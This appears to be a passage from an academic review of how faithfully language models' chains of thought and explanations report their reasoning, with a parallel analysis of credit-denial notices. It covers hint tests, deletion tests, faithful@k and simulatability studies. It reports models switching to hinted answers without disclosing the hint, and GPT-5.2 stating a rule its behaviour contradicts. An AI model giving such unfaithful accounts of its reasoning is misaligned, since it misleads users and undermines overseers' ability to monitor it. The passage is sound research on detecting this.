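Redundancy could also explain why deleting a sentence of written reasoning often doesn't change a model's answer. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 language models and asked each model to answer again from what was left. They call the share of deletions that changed the answer "necessity". When models classified short film reviews as positive or negative, necessity was 88.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 0.1% for GPT-5.4. Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning decorative if it has very low necessity and does little to improve accuracy.

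They concede that a model with several routes to its answer would look decorative even if it reasoned genuinely, and they try to rule this out with a bound. If a model has $k$ independent routes, each sufficient on its own, deleting one step can disrupt at most one of them. They infer that necessity is at most $1/k$, and therefore that

$$k \le \lceil 1/\text{necessity} \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For GPT-5.4, $1/0.001$ is 1,000. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that the model would need at least 1,000 routes to judge a film review, which is absurd, so redundancy can't be the explanation. But their inequality gives a maximum. It allows GPT-5.4 at most 1,000 routes, and two would satisfy it.

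Two routes would also be enough to explain the score. If each is sufficient and they share no steps, the model still produces the same answer when one is disrupted. Necessity is then zero, not one half, and it would also be zero with three routes or 300. A small positive score doesn't imply many routes either. Suppose the model has two routes for 999 of every 1,000 reviews, and one route for the remaining review, with every step needed. Average necessity would be 0.1%. MiniMax-M2.5 scored 37%, which Basu and Chakraborty take to mean about three routes, but a model with one route for 37% of the reviews and two for the rest would get the same score.

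One route open to the model in this experiment was to reread the review, which was still in the prompt that asked for a new answer. The model could also reread the review in a companion test, where GPT-5.4 recovered its answer 98.2% of the time from a single step and the review.

Reasoning lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy on the reviews by one percentage point, which is better evidence that some of the reasoning text was unnecessary. But unnecessary text can still be accurate. Given a review that included "very, very slow", GPT-5.4 wrote that "slow" pointed to a flaw and that the tone was critical. No single deletion changed its verdict, but the model may well have relied on the word "slow".

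Some of Basu and Chakraborty's own results suggest that low necessity partly reflects redundancy. They wrote artificial film reviews with either one clear cue or several conflicting ones, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. For three models they had classed as decorative, necessity was between 3% and 18% with one cue and between 28% and 35% with conflicting cues. When the steps all repeat the same point, removing one loses no information, but a step that gives the only argument for one side is harder to replace.

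Basu and Chakraborty's most dramatic case is less secure. Kimi-K2.5 solved 2% of a set of mathematics problems when asked to answer directly and 96% when it wrote out its reasoning, yet deleting a single step changed only 1.4% of its answers. Taken at face value, these results mean that the model needed its chain of reasoning but almost no individual step in it. But without reasoning, the same model got only 3% of the film reviews right, where guessing would get about half. Basu and Chakraborty tried stricter output formats, got 0%, and concluded that the model can't answer without reasoning. Scores that far below chance suggest that the model often failed to give a usable answer.

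### Incomplete or unfaithful

Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava defend the second claim most fully in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, which appeared at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026. They argue that a language model's computation is spread over many components at once, so any account of it in ordinary sentences has to shorten it and leave parts out. A chain of thought that omits a hint may therefore be a compressed report of real reasoning. They think the hint test is useful for measuring whether a model reports a known intervention, but that this is not the same as faithfulness.

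They first reproduced the result they object to. Three small models answered science and general-knowledge questions with a hint from a Stanford professor, a hint in the question's metadata, or black squares marking an option. In every combination of model, hint and dataset, the test flagged about 80% or more of the answers that switched to the hinted option, because the reasoning did not acknowledge the hint. For two larger models, the rate fell as low as 65%.

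The language model that judged these acknowledgements made many mistakes. On 100 cases that Zaman and Srivastava also labelled by hand, it found only 31% of the real acknowledgements (its recall), and only 36% of those it reported were real (its precision). Its accuracy was 80%. Together, these figures imply about 16 acknowledgements in the hand labels and 14 in the judge's, with only five in common. The judge missed about as many acknowledgements as it wrongly reported, so the overall rate is probably about right, but its label on any one chain is unreliable. Zaman and Srivastava repeated their main comparisons using only chains that never mentioned the hint's wording, and the trends held.

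They then ran two other tests on the flagged chains. In the filler test, a chain counts as faithful if replacing it with three dots changes the answer. In the unlearning test of Tutek and colleagues, a chain counts as faithful if unlearning at least one of its steps changes the answer the model gives without written reasoning. The next table combines the results for the professor hint across the three datasets.

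| Model | Chains flagged by the hint test | Faithful by the filler test | Faithful by the unlearning test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1,497 | 565 of 1,497 (38%) | 264 of 985 (27%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 280 | 89 of 280 (32%) | 133 of 173 (77%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 643 | 53 of 118 (45%) | 49 of 58 (84%) |

The denominators differ because some chains were empty and because the unlearning test applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without its reasoning. For Llama 3 8B, the 84% comes from fewer than a tenth of the flagged chains. The results also vary a lot by dataset and hint. Neither test rescued any of Gemma's 83 flagged chains on one set of yes-or-no questions. With the metadata hint, the filler test rescued one of 659 flagged chains from Llama 3.3 70B. With the black-squares hint, it rescued 72% of flagged chains from Qwen3-32B on one dataset.

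#### Relying on the equation in dispute

Both tests measure influence. Zaman and Srivastava deny that a faithful explanation must mention every influential factor, but they defend chains of thought as faithful by showing that the text, or the knowledge it expresses, influences the answer. Someone who doubts that influence makes an explanation faithful has no reason to accept this defense.

The two tests also require nearly opposite results. A chain passes the filler test if removing it changes the answer, but qualifies for the unlearning test only if the answer stays the same. A chain can therefore count as faithful under one test or the other whether or not the answer depended on the text.

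The "at least one step" rule makes the unlearning test even more lenient. A chain of five steps passes if one step matters, even if the other four describe things that never happened. Longer chains also have more chances to pass by accident. In the controls, unlearning a step typically changed about 3% of the answers to other questions. At that rate, a five-step chain would pass by accident about 14% of the time, which is far too rarely to explain the results for the two Llama models. But the answers in the experiment had already switched once because of a hint, so they may have been easier to change than those in the controls.

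The pass rate also depends on how hard the experimenters train the model to forget. Zaman and Srivastava tuned the method for Gemma on one set of science questions. Doubling the size of the training updates raised the share of chains that passed from 27% to 80%, but lowered the share of control answers left intact from 96.5% to 88.6%. They chose a setting that kept at least 95% of control answers intact. That is a sensible choice, but neither 27% nor 80% is a good estimate of how many chains are faithful, because the rate changes so much with the setting.

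Zaman and Srivastava reply that no single measure captures faithfulness. They write in the published abstract, "We do not claim all CoTs are faithful", and claim only that omitting the hint does not prove a chain unfaithful. The two tests support a conditional version of this claim, which is that anyone who accepts them as measures of faithfulness can't also treat the hint test as decisive. Someone who rejects all three measures learns little from their disagreement.

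### Asking the model many times

If a model leaves out the hint only because its account is compressed, some of its accounts should include it. Zaman and Srivastava therefore generated 128 responses to each question and calculated the chance that at least one of $k$ would disclose the hint. They call this faithful@k:

$$\text{faithful@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right].$$

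$n$ is the number of responses that gave the hinted answer, $c$ is the number of those that acknowledged the hint, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over questions. The fraction is the probability that none of $k$ responses drawn from the $n$ acknowledges the hint. If 100 responses give the hinted answer and five of them acknowledge the hint, faithful@1 is 0.05 and faithful@16 is 0.59.

With the professor hint, Gemma's score reached almost 0.9 at $k = 16$, averaged over the datasets, while the two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. With the metadata and black-square hints, the small models' scores barely rose, with one exception. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise for the professor hint as a sign of incompleteness and the flat curves as a sign of something closer to real unfaithfulness.

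The obvious objection is that this picks out the model's best attempts. A user normally sees one response, and a mention of the professor in another response doesn't help her. If every question had the same rate of disclosure, a score of 0.9 at $k = 16$ would require only about 13% of responses to disclose the hint. A response that does mention the professor also explains its own answer, and the model may have reached the user's answer differently.

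Zaman and Srivastava agree that faithful@k can't show, for any one question, whether the hint shaped every response or the model was only occasionally faithful. One of their three reasons for preferring the first interpretation is that the score rises steadily with $k$, which they say random faithfulness would not produce. But random faithfulness would also produce a rise, because if each response independently discloses the hint with probability $q$, the chance of at least one disclosure in $k$ responses is $1-(1-q)^k$, which increases with $k$ whenever $q$ is between 0 and 1.

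Chance can produce both rising and flat curves if the hints have different starting rates. This counts against another argument, that chance would produce similar growth for every hint even if the starting rates differed. With $q$ at 10%, the probability of at least one disclosure reaches 81% by the sixteenth response, compared with 1.6% when $q$ is 0.1%. The flat curves show that models very rarely disclose those hints, but they don't show why.

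Their third reason is that chains of thought that don't mention the hint still carry some of its influence to the answer. But they averaged this effect over questions, so it can't show that the hint influenced every response to any single question.

Zaman and Srivastava themselves raise a further ambiguity. A model may have only one route to its answer, which uses the hint, and fail to mention the hint. Or it may have several routes, only one of which uses the hint, and describe another. The second case is overdetermination again, and the chain might accurately describe a route the model took. Faithful@k would probably rise in both cases, so researchers would need a model whose routes they already knew to tell the two apart.

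### Influence through text that omits the hint

Zaman and Srivastava also ask how a hint reaches the answer. It might act directly, with the chain added as a justification, or it might change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. Causal mediation analysis splits an effect into these two parts. Let $p_h(x,c)$ be the probability of the hinted answer given the question $x$ and the chain $c$. Let $x_h$ be the question with the hint, and $c_h$ a chain that the model wrote after seeing the hint but without mentioning it. Then

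$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}\big[p_h(x_h,c) - p_h(x,c)\big],$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}\big[p_h(x,c_h) - p_h(x,c)\big].$$

The direct effect is the change in the probability of the hinted answer when the hint is added but the original chain of thought is kept. The indirect effect is the change when the hint is left out but the chain of thought it produced replaces the original. If the probability starts at 0.10 and rises to 0.30 with the hint alone and to 0.50 with the new chain alone, the direct effect is 0.20 and the indirect effect is 0.40.

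For the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three datasets. The direct effect was generally larger for the metadata hint, which gives the answer away, and the indirect effect was generally larger for the black squares. With Qwen3-32B, chains written under the metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that chains that omit a hint can still carry part of its influence, so they are not purely rationalizations after the fact.

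That depends on what "rationalization" means. The result shows that the text can affect the answer. But suppose the model chose B because of the hint and then wrote a persuasive argument for B. Pasting that argument into a prompt without the hint would probably also make B more likely. Several example chains in Zaman and Srivastava's paper also end by stating the answer, and if the transplanted chains kept those endings, the model may have partly copied them.

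*Thought Branches* (2025) traces the same kind of influence sentence by sentence. The experimenters gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model questions with a professor's wrong answer attached as a hint, and for each question chose a chain of thought that followed the hint without mentioning it. They pasted the first sentence of the chain into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue 100 times, then did the same with the first two sentences, and so on. The model generally reached the hinted answer more often as they pasted in more of the chain.

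This gradual build-up suggests that a hint nudges the many small choices a model makes as it writes out its reasoning, such as which fact to bring up and whether to question a doubtful step. Each choice may become slightly more likely to favour the hinted answer. Suppose a chain of reasoning contains ten such choices, and the model gives the hinted answer if at least four favour it. If the hint raises each choice's chance of favouring that answer from 20% to 30%, the chance that the model gives it rises from 12% to 35%, though no single sentence would look strange.

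On this account, the model may leave out the professor's opinion without ever deciding to conceal it, because training rewards reasoning that leads to correct answers and mentioning a hint seldom helps with that. Every written step may also have contributed to the answer. The omission can still mislead readers, though. In informal checks, even models that could easily answer the question on their own often accepted reasoning that a hint had influenced.

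### When an omission misleads

Two of Zaman and Srivastava's examples show how hard it can be to separate an incomplete account from a false one. In the first, scientists have found fossilized wood in a desert, and the question asks what the area used to be. A model first answered "desert". With a professor's hint pointing to "forest", it wrote that fossilized wood indicates trees, that trees dominate forests, and that the area used to be a forest. The hint is missing, but the reasons are good ones and may have helped to produce the answer. (The hints in this experiment could point to any option that the model had not chosen, so some pointed to the right one.)

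In the second, the question asks what kind of electrical path a computer needs. Without a hint, a model reasoned that the path must be complete and answered "closed". With metadata pointing to "open", it wrote that the path must be "unobstructed" and therefore open. If the model chose the word "unobstructed" because it was already going to answer "open", then the chain has a fault beyond omission, because it presents as a reason for the answer something that the answer produced.

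Barez and colleagues make a similar distinction. They describe a chain that leaves out an internal shortcut, such as Claude's method of addition, as "lossy, not false", and still useful if someone validates it. They call a chain that rationalizes a hinted answer "actively misleading", because it describes a different decision process from the one the model used. In reply to Zaman and Srivastava, they say that hint tests may overstate unfaithfulness, but that any notable amount of it is still dangerous. This is a point about risk and doesn't establish which of the flagged chains are false.

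An accurate but incomplete explanation can mislead a reader who takes the stated reasons to be all the reasons. Suppose the bank that requires both conditions writes, "We approved your loan because you have a steady job." This is true, but an applicant who takes it as the whole explanation may run up debts before she applies again, and be refused. "Your steady job was one of the things we required" would omit the same factor without misleading her. The hint cases are closer to the first wording, because a chain of thought that gives an argument for B and concludes "therefore B" encourages the reader to think that the argument determined the answer.

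Zaman and Srivastava suggest that an explanation has enough detail when an observer could use it to reproduce the model's prediction. They note that a chain of thought could meet this standard and still leave out the hint. But it would let the observer reproduce only the answer the model gave, not the one it would have given without the professor's hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) identifies cases in which a reader can't predict even the model's actual answer from the chain of thought. Researchers would not traditionally call these chains unfaithful, because they name no false cause.

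## The view that the standard depends on what the explanation is for

Shanklin and colleagues agree that a faithful explanation must make an accurate claim about the model, but they point out that the claim can be ambiguous. "We approved your loan because you have a steady job" can be read as giving one reason or the only reason. Similarly, a rationale that picks out two fields on a loan form could mean that the decision depended on those fields, or that they were enough to support it. A list of attribution scores could be a prediction of how the output would change if each field changed, a ranking, or only a way of picking the top few fields. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the requirement of faithfulness is incomplete until someone decides what the explanation claims, and that the explanation's purpose should guide that choice.

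This doesn't make accuracy a matter of taste. The purpose selects the claim, and the model's behaviour then makes the claim true or false.

### Three choices in a test

Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published criteria in a common form, with three choices in each: which altered inputs to compare with the original (the comparisons), which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour (the assessment), and how to combine the results into one score (the aggregation).

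One of the eight is explanation infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed for attribution scores. Let $s(x)$ be the model's score for the output being explained, $\phi$ the list of attributions and $I$ a change subtracted from the input, drawn at random from a distribution that the tester picks. Infidelity is

$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [\,s(x) - s(x-I)\,]\big)^2\Big].$$

The term $\phi^\top I$ is the fall in the score that the attributions predict, found by multiplying each attribution by the change in its feature and adding the results. The term in square brackets is the actual fall. The comparisons are between $x$ and $x-I$, the assessment is the squared gap between the predicted and actual falls, and the aggregation is the average, with lower averages being better.

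The choice of comparisons alone can determine whether an explanation counts as faithful. Suppose removing low debt from an application lowers its score by 3, removing the steady job lowers it by 1, and removing both lowers it by 6. The attributions 3 and 1 have an infidelity of zero if the tester removes one field at a time. If the tester removes both together, the attributions predict a fall of 4 instead of 6, so the squared gap is 4.

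Another of the eight criteria measures the correlation between the sum of a group of features' attributions and the fall in the score when the group is replaced. Doubling every attribution would leave this correlation unchanged but would spoil a perfect infidelity score. After doubling, an explanation should still pass if it claims only to give the relative sizes of the effects, but should fail if it claims to give the effects themselves.

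### Opposite rankings

To show that such criteria can contradict each other, Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four yes-or-no features, which gives a score of 20 when all four are present. They compare three lists of attributions for that output. For the two criteria that need a rationale, they take the two features with the highest attributions. (Comprehensiveness is the fall in the score when the rationale is removed, and sufficiency is the fall when everything else is removed.)

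| Attributions for features 1 to 4 | Rationale | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation scores best on each criterion. Features 2 and 3 on their own give a score of 7, and features 3 and 4 on their own give 6, so the rationale with 2 and 3 does slightly better on sufficiency. Removing 2 and 3 leaves a score of 5, while removing 3 and 4 leaves only 1, so the rationale with 3 and 4 does better on comprehensiveness. The attributions in the top row equal the drops in score when each feature is removed singly, so their infidelity is zero, but that explanation scores worst on the other two criteria.

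Adding a feature never lowers the model's score, so the model isn't unusual, and there is no noise that more data would remove. Shanklin and colleagues infer that the criteria share one idea of faithfulness but differ in how they make it specific. They reject the views that the criteria rest on rival ideas of faithfulness or that they measure the same quantity with different errors.

That inference seems right for the criteria they chose, but it follows partly from how they set up their framework. The framework allows only tests that judge an explanation by the model's scores on the original and altered inputs, so every criterion that fits uses the same behavioural standard of accuracy. They acknowledge that someone who requires the model's internal computation to run through the explanation would be disputing the standard itself. The framework therefore doesn't settle the dispute with Barez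 and colleagues. A bank could use it to choose between sufficiency and comprehensiveness, but not to decide whether a letter that passes both should also describe the model's steps.

### What a denial notice claims

Credit-denial notices are a good case for this view because the law covers their purpose and required contents in some detail. The duty to give reasons comes from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Regulation B implements. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history, in which Congress wanted applicants to learn, for example, that they had changed jobs too recently or already owed too much. Shanklin and colleagues add a second purpose from the same history, discouraging discrimination by making creditors state their grounds.

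*Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official interpretation of the regulation, requires that the reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A creditor that uses a scoring system must disclose every factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant can't see what a factor such as the age of their car has to do with credit. The CFPB doesn't require a fixed number of reasons, but it thinks more than four are unlikely to help.

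The creditor "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". It may write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". The required content is therefore a fairly bare factor claim. The applicant can infer that the factor counted against her, since it appears among the reasons for a refusal, but the creditor doesn't have to state a rule or a procedure. The word "principal" implies that the factors named mattered more than those left out. An omission can also violate this standard, whatever one thinks about omissions from a chain of thought.

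The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026. The National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* lists core changes to the rules on discrimination by effect, statements that discourage applicants, and special lending programmes. The new rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*. The CFPB's text still included the comments on principal reasons after that date. In 2025 the bureau withdrew two circulars stressing that the duty applies in full to complex algorithms, but Shanklin and colleagues note that the duty rests on the statute and the regulation.

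The official interpretation gives two examples of acceptable methods for selecting reasons. A creditor can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Both methods require each factor to have its own score, as on a scorecard that adds up points. When a model's factors interact, someone has to decide how to divide the output among them before each factor can have a score.

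### The Wells Fargo procedure

In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) at Wells Fargo consider a bank that refuses applicants when a model puts their probability of default above a threshold. For each refused applicant, they propose choosing a reference applicant whom the model would approve. They then take the difference between the two applicants' log-odds of default (the logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of no default) and divide it among the factors. Each factor's share is its Shapley value with the reference applicant as the baseline. The factors with the largest shares become the reasons in the notice.

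The shares add up to the whole difference whichever reference the bank picks, and Nair and colleagues write that "any reference point will work for our methodology". But the reference can change which reason comes first. Suppose the log-odds rise by 0.1 for each percentage point of income spent on debt and by 0.5 for each late payment. A refused applicant spends 50% of her income on debt and has made three late payments. If the bank compares her with a near-perfect applicant, who spends 10% and has never paid late, debt accounts for 4.0 of the difference and late payments for 1.5. If it compares her with someone who was barely approved, who spends 45% and has never paid late, debt accounts for 0.5 and late payments still for 1.5, so late payments become the top reason.

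Nair and colleagues say that very high reference values are commonly used, and suggest that the median or another percentile would be more reasonable. They also consider using the nearest point at which the applicant would be approved, or the nearest she could reach by changing only factors she controls. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the legal setting favours a reference close to the threshold. The notice explains why the bank refused the applicant rather than approving her, and one of the official examples uses applicants who barely passed. An applicant who wants to qualify next time also needs to know where she fell short. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows a reference near the threshold, but their illustration uses a stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile of each predictor.

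The setting gives much less guidance on interactions. Shanklin and colleagues describe an applicant with a short credit history and high utilization (she uses much of her available credit). Together these raise her log-odds by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. A missed payment adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The procedure splits the 4 equally between the two interacting factors, giving each 2, so a notice with two reasons lists the missed payment and the inquiries. Yet correcting the utilization alone would lower the log-odds by the full 4, more than correcting either listed factor.

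Suppose this applicant is 3.5 above the threshold. If her utilization figure is a mistake, fixing it would get her the loan, but the notice gives her no reason to check it. Fixing either named factor alone would not get her the loan.

A bank might respond by ranking each factor by the effect of correcting it alone. But if the penalty of 4 applies when either factor is bad, and both are, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place. This ranking would then give neither factor any credit, while the Shapley shares would still be 2 and 2.

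Shanklin and colleagues make the procedure's implicit standard explicit by rewriting it in their three components. For notices with a fixed number of reasons $k$, choosing the largest shares is the same as choosing the notice $N$ with the highest value of

$$\mathrm{Corr}_{D}\Big(s(x) - s(x^{\setminus D}),\ \frac{|N \cap D|}{k}\Big).$$

$D$ is a randomly drawn group of factors, $x^{\setminus D}$ is the application with those factors set to the reference's values, and the fraction is the proportion of the notice's factors that are in $D$. The procedure favours notices whose factors tend to be in the groups that make the most difference. This is one reasonable reading of "principal reasons", but the regulation doesn't require it. Shanklin and colleagues hold that anyone who uses it should have to explain why dividing up joint effects should take priority over showing applicants which correction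 would help most.

A correct division may also not settle how the notice should be worded. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) applies the same kind of Shapley value to blocks of related fields. It points out that a large share for the revolving credit block doesn't show whether the problem was high utilization, a high balance or a low limit. It also notes that the choice of reference isn't justified by the fact that the shares add up exactly.

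Other laws are designed more directly for correcting errors. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that from 1 January 2027 banks in Colorado will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan, and give them a way to correct it. A customer with a misreported utilization figure could find the mistake there even if the figure ranked fifth among the reasons for the denial. She would learn much less from the full list of data than from the notice about which entries mattered, so the list doesn't replace the notice.

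The purpose of an explanation can therefore determine how much a bank has to claim. A refused applicant who is told "level of debt" may have received everything the regulation entitles her to. Suppose the bank adds, "Our system checked your debt first and stopped there," when its model compared her whole profile with those of past borrowers. The CFPB's comments on accuracy are about factors, so the added sentence wouldn't obviously break the rule. It would still be false, even though the bank didn't have to include it.

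### Explanations as aids to prediction

The educational purpose of the notices suggests a more general standard, that a good explanation lets people work out what the model would do with a different input. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) apply this standard to language models' explanations of their own answers. They object to hint tests because hints mislead newer models less and less often, so the tests will have little left to measure.

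They turned seven datasets into questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee is likely to leave. Each of 18 models answered a question and explained its answer. A second model, the predictor, then saw the question and the answer, and had to predict what the first model would say about a similar case. It made one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The similar cases came from the same datasets and, in six of the seven, differed from the original in at most two features. There were 1,000 pairs of cases from each dataset and five predictors. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

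$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}.$$

NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain, and Acc is the predictors' accuracy. An NSG of 1 means the explanations made perfect prediction possible, and a negative value means they made prediction worse. The next table gives results for five of the models. Its last column is the share of cases that Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading, in which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation.

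| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | Highly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Explanations improved prediction for all 18 models, with NSG between 11.0% and 36.5%. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen 3 32B, whose NSG was 35.6%, even a predictor that always chose the model's most likely answer would have reached only 77.8%.

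The averages combine subjects with very different results. NSG was 42.8% on diabetes questions and 6.0% on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit. On those dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B's explanations made prediction much worse (NSG −30.4%). In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let the car go straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It explained that with equal numbers it would not take active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

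This is a false rule claim. The predictive standard detects it, but measures that correlate effects with mentions don't reliably do so. Changing two features at a time can also reveal interactions. The label "highly misleading" is a little too strong, though, because Mayne and colleagues' definition requires all five predictors to be wrong with the explanation but doesn't require them to have been right without it. Some of these explanations may have been unhelpful rather than misleading.

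The tester still has to choose the comparisons, as Shanklin and colleagues would expect. Mayne and colleagues borrow an example in which a model compares the weights of a hummingbird and a pea to explain that the hummingbird is heavier. Asking whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill would mostly test whether the predictor knows what the model believes about dollar bills. For Qwen 3 32B, NSG was lower when the altered cases were further from the original, so a score describes how well explanations work for cases within a certain distance of the original.

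### Important features and misleading explanations

If faithfulness were mostly a matter of naming influential factors, one might expect misleading explanations to be concentrated among the most influential features, because a poor account of those features harms prediction most. To check this, Mayne and colleagues calculated, for each feature, how much more often explanations were highly misleading when that feature differed between the two cases. They compared this ratio with a similar one for how often the model's answer changed.

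Overall, a factor's impact on the answers was only weakly related to its effect on the rate of misleading explanations. On questions about whether breast cancer would recur, the degree of malignancy had the most impact on the answers, but changing it left the rate about the same. Changing whether the patient had received radiation therapy multiplied the rate by 1.83. The relation was strong in the datasets on employees leaving their jobs and on income, and almost absent in the one on diabetes.

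So the importance of a feature is a poor guide to whether the model's explanation conveys how the model uses it. It is somewhat surprising that the relation is so weak, because a feature that never changes the answer gives predictors few chances to go wrong. The analysis is limited because two features often changed together, so a feature's ratio partly reflects whatever changed with it. In the income data, the rate of misleading explanations stayed about the same when race, sex or age changed. Mayne and colleagues conclude from this that the models were mostly struggling to articulate their reasoning rather than hiding bias. But the ratio would also be close to 1 for a characteristic that the model hardly used, regardless of its explanations.

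### Good predictions from a false procedure

In the earlier example, the bank requires both low debt and a steady job, and the applicant has both. An observer has to predict what the bank would do if she had only low debt, only a steady job, or neither. The bank would refuse her in all three cases. Suppose the observer gets two of the three right without any letter. If he reads a letter that says both conditions were required, he gets all three right, and the NSG is 1. If he reads the letter that says either would have been enough, he predicts two approvals and one refusal. He then gets only one right, and the NSG is −1.

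Suppose the bank adds a false statement to the correct letter, saying that its model checked the debt first and then the job, when the model really compares whole profiles. The observer's predictions don't change, so the NSG is still 1.

Claude's account of adding 36 and 59 is even harder to assess by this standard. Anyone who knows that the model adds correctly can predict its answers to similar sums without an explanation. Accuracy without the explanation is therefore 100%, and the formula divides zero by zero whichever method the account describes.

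A control experiment by Mayne and colleagues shows that an explanation can help predict a model's behavior without describing the model's steps. To test whether any plausible explanation would help a predictor as much as the model's own, they replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The replacements described another model's decision, but they still produced an NSG of 28.0% to 33.2%, depending on the family, compared with 30.2% to 35.9% for the models' own explanations. In every family, the replacements produced at least 88% of the gain from the models' own explanations.

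Mayne and colleagues emphasize the remaining difference of 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which was statistically reliable, and take it as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. That is a fair reading, but most of the gain evidently doesn't depend on such knowledge. Models from different families may reason alike, in which case a borrowed explanation could be roughly true of both. Explanations also reduced the predictors' tendency to predict changes that didn't occur. When the answer stayed the same, one predictor wrongly predicted a change 35.4% of the time without an explanation and 18.2% with one. Almost any sensible argument for the original answer might have had some of that effect.

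At least for the Qwen 3 family, the models' explanations to users also predicted their behaviour better than their reasoning did, even though the explanations averaged 135 words and the reasoning 722. A user who wants to know what the model will do next is therefore probably better off with the explanation. But an investigator can't conclude from this that the explanation is also the better record of what the model did.

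The rule is enough for the applicant deciding whether to pay off her debts, but not for an engineer who plans to delete half of the stored profiles from the bank's model. An engineer who read a letter about separate checks on debt and employment would expect the deletion to change nothing, when a correct account of the procedure would show that some decisions may change. The predictive standard could capture this difference by requiring observers to predict the effects of changes to the model as well as to its input, but they would then need an explanation that describes the computation.

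## Whether influence and faithful reporting come apart in language models

Treating influence as a test of faithfulness would do little harm in practice if reasoning that influences a model's answer were nearly always faithful. To find out whether it is, researchers have to measure influence and some form of accurate reporting separately and check whether they occur together.

### Influence and acknowledgement in the same chains

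*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compares eight language models of three types. Instruction-tuned models learn to follow instructions and give answers people like. Reasoning models are trained further, by reinforcement learning, to write long chains of thought. Distilled models learn to imitate the output of a stronger reasoning model, here DeepSeek-R1. The models answered multiple-choice questions on common sense, law-school admission tests and graduate-level science, among other subjects. Most of the datasets were ones on which earlier work had found that written reasoning helped little, because the researchers wanted to know whether the reasoning there had no effect on the answers or affected them without improving them.

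They stopped each chain after every step and made the model answer at once. Let $P$ be the prompt, $r_1, \ldots, r_i$ the first $i$ steps and $A_f$ the answer the model eventually gave. Its confidence after step $i$ is

$$c_i = p(A_f \mid P, r_1, \ldots, r_i),$$

and the values from $c_0$ to the end of the chain form a confidence curve. If the curve starts high and stays flat, the model would have given the same answer without reasoning. A rising curve shows that the steps moved it towards the answer.

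Reasoning changed the distilled models' answers in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for the instruction-tuned models and 24% for the reasoning models. The 65% probably overstates how much the content of the reasoning mattered. A distilled version of Qwen with 32 billion parameters got 86% of the commonsense questions right after reasoning but only 19% before, which is about what guessing among the five options would give. It seems unlikely that the model knew so little common sense, since it got 86% of law-school reading questions right without any reasoning. When it was forced to answer the commonsense questions before reasoning, its answers may have been close to arbitrary. A random pick from five options differs from the final answer 80% of the time, so reasoning would appear to change most answers even if almost any text would have been enough to get a sensible answer.

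Tasks also vary widely around the 24% average. On the analytical part of the law-school test, reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 32% to 89%, so it must have changed the answer to at least 57% of the questions.

The instruction-tuned models mostly had flat curves, except on the difficult science questions. The distilled models' curves rose, often sharply near the end and frequently at the last step. Lewis-Lim and colleagues suggest that these models therefore needed the whole chain. But the curve would look the same if the last step stated the answer and the model copied it. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to remove earlier steps and keep the last one.

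To measure disclosure, they ran a hint test. The cues were a professor's opinion and an answer in the question's metadata, each pointing to a randomly chosen option. When a model switched to the cued answer, GPT-4.1 judged whether the chain of thought gave the cue as a reason. They expected chains that left out the cue to have flat curves, since the reasoning would not change an answer the cue had already settled.

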